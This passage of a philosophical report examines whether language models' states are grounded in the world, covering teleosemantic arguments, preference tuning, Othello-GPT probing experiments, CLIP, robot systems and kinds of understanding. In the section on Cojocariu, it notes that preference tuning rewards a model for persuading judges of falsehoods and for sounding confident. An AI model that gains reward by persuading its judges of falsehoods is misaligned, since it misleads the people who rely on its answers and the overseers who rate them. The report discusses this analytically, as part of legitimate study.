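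In the compass example, one network of words fits the world in several ways. In their 2023 objection, Coelho Mollo and Millière instead start with indefinitely many networks, each internally consistent, and ask what singles out the ones that suit our world. A vocabulary in which the sun rose in the west could be as consistent as ours. People have a suitable vocabulary, and it would be a miracle if they had come by it through luck, so something in the world must have shaped it.

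Coelho Mollo and Millière did think that structure might help. Their preprint describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models small grids made of text characters and a few examples of which positions went with words such as "left" or "north". GPT-3, the largest model tested, could then apply related words it had not been shown, even when the grid was rotated. The few labelled examples served the same purpose as pointing north and east. The preprint also reports that the vectors of 12 models trained only on text are arranged, overall, much like those of 14 models trained only on images, and that the match improves as the models get larger.

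The philosopher Anders Søgaard has proposed using this kind of match to ground words by pairing a language model's word vectors with a vision model's vectors for objects. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) examines the proposal critically. One reason to doubt it, from Step 2, is that the image vectors are representations too. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that, more generally, *some* mapping between two structures is trivially easy to find when there are enough objects to choose from, so a match counts towards reference only together with causes and a history.

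### The exception for "and"

Coelho Mollo and Millière allow one exception, the word "and", whose meaning seems to consist entirely in its relations to other expressions. It passes the swapping test that "east" fails, because "it is wet" follows from "it is cold and wet" but not from "it is cold or wet". A model that learned these relations from text might have the whole meaning of "and".

The 2023 preprint mentions this exception in a side note, well after the elimination argument. The June 2025 revision includes it in the elimination argument, where it belongs because it limits step 2. Coelho Mollo and Millière could defend the step by saying that "and" doesn't need referential grounding because it doesn't refer to anything. They mention this reply in the preprint without committing to it. Either way, the conclusion holds at most for expressions that are about things in the world, which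 is how step 1 frames the question.

### Rhee's referential profiles

In a June 2026 paper, Rhee argues for a larger role for relations between words. Rhee accepts that these relations are not enough alone, but objects to "referential atomism", the habit of picturing reference as a line from one word to one thing. Rhee replaces this picture with the referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, corrections and other routes by which an expression can lead to its object. One person may connect "Paris" with a childhood trip and another with a map. They can still talk about the same city because they can correct each other and tell it apart from Paris, Texas.

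A language model has never been to Paris, but people's dealings with the city have shaped how they write about it. Training turns those patterns in their writing into numerical relations, and context determines which relations are active. Those that fit the French city must be active after "The Louvre is in" but suppressed after "Paris, Texas". Rhee therefore sees relational structure as the means by which a model gets any referential grounding it has, not as an alternative to such grounding.

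This does not overturn the elimination argument. "Sunrise" is close to "east" in people's writing because the sun rises in the east, and Rhee, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, traces such patterns back to the world. But Rhee does point out that the two conditions leave vague what a state is about. A state shaped by training on millions of sentences carries information about many things at once, including the city of Paris, the word "Paris" and the habits of travel writers. To say which of these the state is about on a given occasion, one probably has to look at its relations to other states.

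Rhee's argument is weaker where it moves from how people recognise reference to what reference is. Rhee points out that nobody can look inside another speaker's head, so people judge whether someone is referring to Paris by whether that person draws the right distinctions and accepts corrections. That seems true, but people also judge whether someone is in pain by behaviour such as wincing, which is not the same thing as being in pain.

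## Judging a system's grounding and what it shows about understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that whether a system's states are about the world depends on how training shaped them. Adding a camera or a robot arm makes no difference unless the system learns to use it in training. The verdicts on referential grounding below come from their June 2025 text and their 2026 blog post. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't assess each system for the other kinds of grounding, so the last column gives this report's own judgments, based on their definitions.

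| System | Referential grounding | Other kinds of grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Text model with pre-training only | Possible in narrow domains such as board games | Relational, and epistemic if its weights count as a store of facts |
| Preference-tuned chatbot | Yes | The same |
| CLIP, which matches images with captions | Poor candidate | Relational, and sensorimotor if encoding an image counts as perception |
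| SayCan, a robot that takes directions from a separate language model | No more than the language model already had | The language model's own |
| Newer vision-language-action models | Plausibly more than the model they build on | Sensorimotor, plus whatever they inherit |

Communicative grounding is missing because it depends on how a system handles a particular conversation.

### The case for the chatbot

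In pre-training, a prediction is right if it matches the next token, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function and accept that it concerns only language. They therefore look for an ultimate function, something the model achieves by predicting tokens, where success depends on what the world is like.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplest example of how a model gets such a function is tuning for factual accuracy alone. The pre-trained model already has states that carry information about where the Eiffel Tower is, because the people who wrote about the tower mostly knew its location. Tuning then keeps the states that lead to "Paris" because they carry that information, which meets the second condition for referential grounding. If the tuned model later puts the tower in Rome, it is wrong about the tower rather than just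 producing an unlikely word. Since a state must have content to be wrong, a chatbot that often makes things up can still be referentially grounded.

Judges, however, see answers on only a small share of the topics a chatbot will discuss. If none of them ever rated an answer about enriched uranium, it's unclear why any of the model's states would have the function of carrying information about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that tuning selects a general mechanism, roughly one for answering in line with whatever the model encodes about the facts. Similarly, neurons in the visual cortex signal the edges of laptops, although they evolved long before laptops existed. But tuning might instead improve many answers separately, and researchers would have to look inside tuned models to find out which it does.

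The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to create meaning. Models learn most of what they can do in pre-training, so it would be odd if their words meant nothing until a comparatively brief adjustment at the end. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that fine-tuning doesn't have to create meaning alone, because pre-training supplies states that carry information about the world and fine-tuning gives some of them the function of carrying it. On their theory, a state's function depends on why training kept it, not on how much training there was.

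That answers Grindrod if one accepts the theory, but it has the strange consequence that a model could go from meaning nothing by "Paris" to meaning the city with hardly any change in its weights. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the theory, or to think that pre-training had already given the word its meaning.

### Do judges select for truth?

In his May 2026 paper, Cojocariu accepts that preference tuning is a real form of selection but asks what it selects for. Teleosemantics became plausible through examples of animals such as frogs. A frog whose fly detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so the animal that represents the fly also suffers from the mistake. In preference tuning, the model has the internal states but the judges have the contact with the world, so Cojocariu concludes that the model only borrows its connection to the world from them.

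Borrowing isn't obviously a defect. Most people borrow their connection to uranium from other people, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states have meaning, not how they got it. Cojocariu argues that the model's case is different with a story about settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. As the settlers adapt to their surroundings, they come to use words such as "outside" and "heavy" differently. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, because its states track text about a world rather than the world itself.

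The story shows that a model can't notice for itself that its surroundings have changed, but not that its states are only about text. A settler's memories of rain don't change when the weather does either, and they are still about rain. The model's advice is perfectly good as a continuation of Earth text, and it is terrible because it is about going outside. Cojocariu could answer that the settlers supply the meaning, but then the story assumes what it was supposed to show.

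His description of what judges do is more damaging. A judge compares an answer with her own beliefs, and training uses only her verdict. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges rank answers by how much truth they contain, but real judges can only rank them by how much truth they seem to contain. A model that persuades a judge of a falsehood gets the same reward as it would for a truth, whereas a frog that swallows a pellet gets no food from it.

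Suppose most judges believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so that tuning would favour the answer "Sydney". The tuned model is mistaken if the function of its states is to help it say what is true, but those states are working correctly if their function is to help it say what judges accept. The training history seems to fit both accounts of their function.

The best reply is probably that judges are right about most capitals, and they are right because of which cities are the capitals. Truth therefore explains most of what tuning kept, just as real foxes explain a rabbit's alarm even if most of its alarms are false. This reply is convincing where judges know the answer or look it up, but less so for a difficult point of tax law, where a judge may go by how confident the answer sounds. A single chatbot could therefore have grounded states on some topics and not on others. Even a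 state that training kept because it pleased judges might be about what people believe, which is still something beyond patterns in text.

In mathematics and programming, developers reward only answers that a computer can check, so they don't need a judge. However, a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong.

### What a model learned from lists of moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes be enough without judges. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues studied in 2023. Beckmann and Queloz describe the experiments in detail in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

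In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the next move from written lists such as "E3, D3, C5". The training data included no boards or rules. It also excluded every game that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, yet the model still predicted legal moves in those games.

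To find out whether the model was keeping track of the board, they trained probes, small separate programs that predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. Linear probes, the simplest kind, made many errors, but slightly more complex ones got the error rate down to 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes also work almost perfectly if they are trained to label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model had encoded the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

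A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so both teams also intervened on the model's activity. Li's team flipped a disc from black to white in the model's internal encoding while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

Later findings are mixed. Yuan and Søgaard reported in 2025 that larger and more recent models form similar internal boards. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite research from 2024 suggesting that Othello-GPT works out the position using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than a single consistent method. Nanda's team had already noticed that the model relied less on its internal board towards the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts need less computation when few moves remain.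 There is also no evidence that the model uses the board to play out future moves.

A collection of shortcuts could still represent the board. But Millière and Buckner note that probes and interventions don't by themselves show that a state can be *wrong*. Showing that also requires a theory of what the state is supposed to represent. They propose a further test that relies on such a theory, and illustrate it with grammar. If a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, researchers can check whether its internal state wrongly encodes the subject as plural, then correct the state and see whether the verb changes. If it does, the original error was probably a misrepresentation.

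The bigger difficulty is extending the Othello result to ordinary text. A list of Othello moves completely determines the position, and a model that loses track of the position will soon name an illegal move. Ordinary text doesn't determine the Eiffel Tower's location in this way. If a novel moves the tower to Rome, pre-training on the novel rewards the model for predicting "Rome". One version of Othello-GPT also learned entirely from random computer-generated games, so there was never a physical board for its states to be about. Its success is good evidence that prediction can produce states that track something beyond the sequence of words, but weaker evidence that those states are about things in the world, such as cities and metals.

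### Cameras and robot bodies

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on a large collection of images and captions to tell which ones belonged together. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it a poor candidate for referential grounding because this training rewards only correct matches within the collection, which they think gives CLIP no function involving the world. This makes CLIP a weaker candidate than a chatbot that has never processed an image. Their judgment is hard to reconcile with their argument about Othello-GPT, in which the model's internal states get their function because tracking the board helps it predict moves. Tracking dogs presumably helps CLIP match captions to photographs of dogs, so its states should be able to get a function in the same way.

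In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and separate software carries them out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. In the body of the June 2025 text, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the model's capacity for referential grounding "remains exactly what it was" before it was connected to the robot, but in their conclusion they say that systems like SayCan "fail to acquire" grounded states. The two statements are consistent only if "acquire" means gaining something new from the robot. They are clearer in their blog post, where they say that a language model on a robot body gains no *new* referential powers. On their theory, if engineers replaced SayCan's language model with a preference-tuned chatbot, the chatbot would keep its grounding.

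The post also discusses newer vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these on images, language, recorded movements and the robot's sense of its own position. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training keeps some states because they help the robot bring about the intended result. If they are right, this would weaken Cojocariu's objection, since a dropped cup is a failure whatever a judge believes. But to the extent that such a model learns by copying recorded movements, its training rewards resemblance to the recordings, which would put it in much the same position as a text model that learns to predict words.

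### Having content and understanding it

Even if every verdict in the table is right, it doesn't follow that any of these systems understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière return to the neurons that detect edges, whose activity represents edges without understanding or knowing anything about them. They suggest that grounded states may be necessary for understanding but aren't sufficient.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. If grounding requires a selection history, the answer seems to be yes. A computer that acquired the same connection strengths as a tuned chatbot by chance would give the same answers, but no training would have given its states a function. So success alone can't prove that a system is grounded. And if understanding is an ability, such as explaining an idea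 and applying it to new cases, then either both machines understand or neither does, regardless of the history that determines whether they are grounded.

People who disagree about whether chatbots understand may mean different things by "understand". For Bender and Koller, it means getting from words to what a speaker is trying to communicate. Suppose someone writes "it's freezing in here" to an assistant that controls the heating, and the assistant replies with the freezing point of water. It has missed the speaker's intent, though its internal states may still be about temperature. Many such failures would support Bender and Koller's doubts about understanding without refuting Coelho Mollo and Millière. Conversely, Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is not evidence that a model can tell what a person wants.

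Harnad asks whether words mean anything to the system that produces them. In his December 2025 commentary, he accepts that a language model can teach people new words. A chatbot can define "zebra" for someone who knows horses and stripes, even if its own words have no connection to the world, because the learner's words already have one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree with all of this about teaching and still insist that the chatbot's sentence is about zebras. If ants happened to trace the same definition in the sand, a reader would gain a true belief about zebras, but only by luck. When a chatbot gets the definition right, it isn't luck, because its answer depends on what people who had seen zebras wrote, even if the word "zebra" means nothing to the chatbot.

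None of the five kinds of grounding covers experience or meaning *to* a system. In Cojocariu's example, a cat stalking a mouse tracks the mouse's position and speed and cares whether it catches the mouse. He argues that children have this sort of contact with things before they learn words for them, and that words get their reference by being coordinated with that contact. Sensorimotor grounding is different, though it may look like the same idea, because a robot could link "mouse" to camera images and movements without feeling anything or caring what happened.

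He also argues that no language-based test can distinguish a system with such experience from one that has only learned to talk like people who have it. If he is right, a chatbot's answers can't show whether it has such experience, so his case against chatbots has to rest on how they learn.

Beckmann and Queloz set experience aside and treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected. They distinguish three types, each of which they look for in a model's internal workings:

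- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a direction in its internal activity, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".
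- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. It also includes keeping track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule. One small network learned a form of addition in which numbers wrap around at 113, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 − 113 = 13. It first memorised its examples and did badly on new sums. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, it became almost perfect on new sums too. Researchers found that it had learned to treat the numbers as angles and add them by rotating around a circle.

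Understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense and referential grounding can each occur without the other. The addition network has the most advanced of their three types of understanding, though its states may not be about anything outside arithmetic. The edge-detecting neurons are about things in the world but don't connect any facts.

Beckmann and Queloz's first two types of understanding still seem to need something like referential grounding. For something to count as a concept, a model must be able to misapply it, and Beckmann and Queloz cite Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about training and functions as one way to explain how it could. State-of-the-world understanding also requires the connections to hold in the actual world. A model trained on the encyclopedia of an invented planet, as detailed and consistent as a real encyclopedia, might be as well organised internally as an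 ordinary model, but there would be no facts about that planet for it to understand. Nobody could tell the two models apart without knowing where their training text came from.
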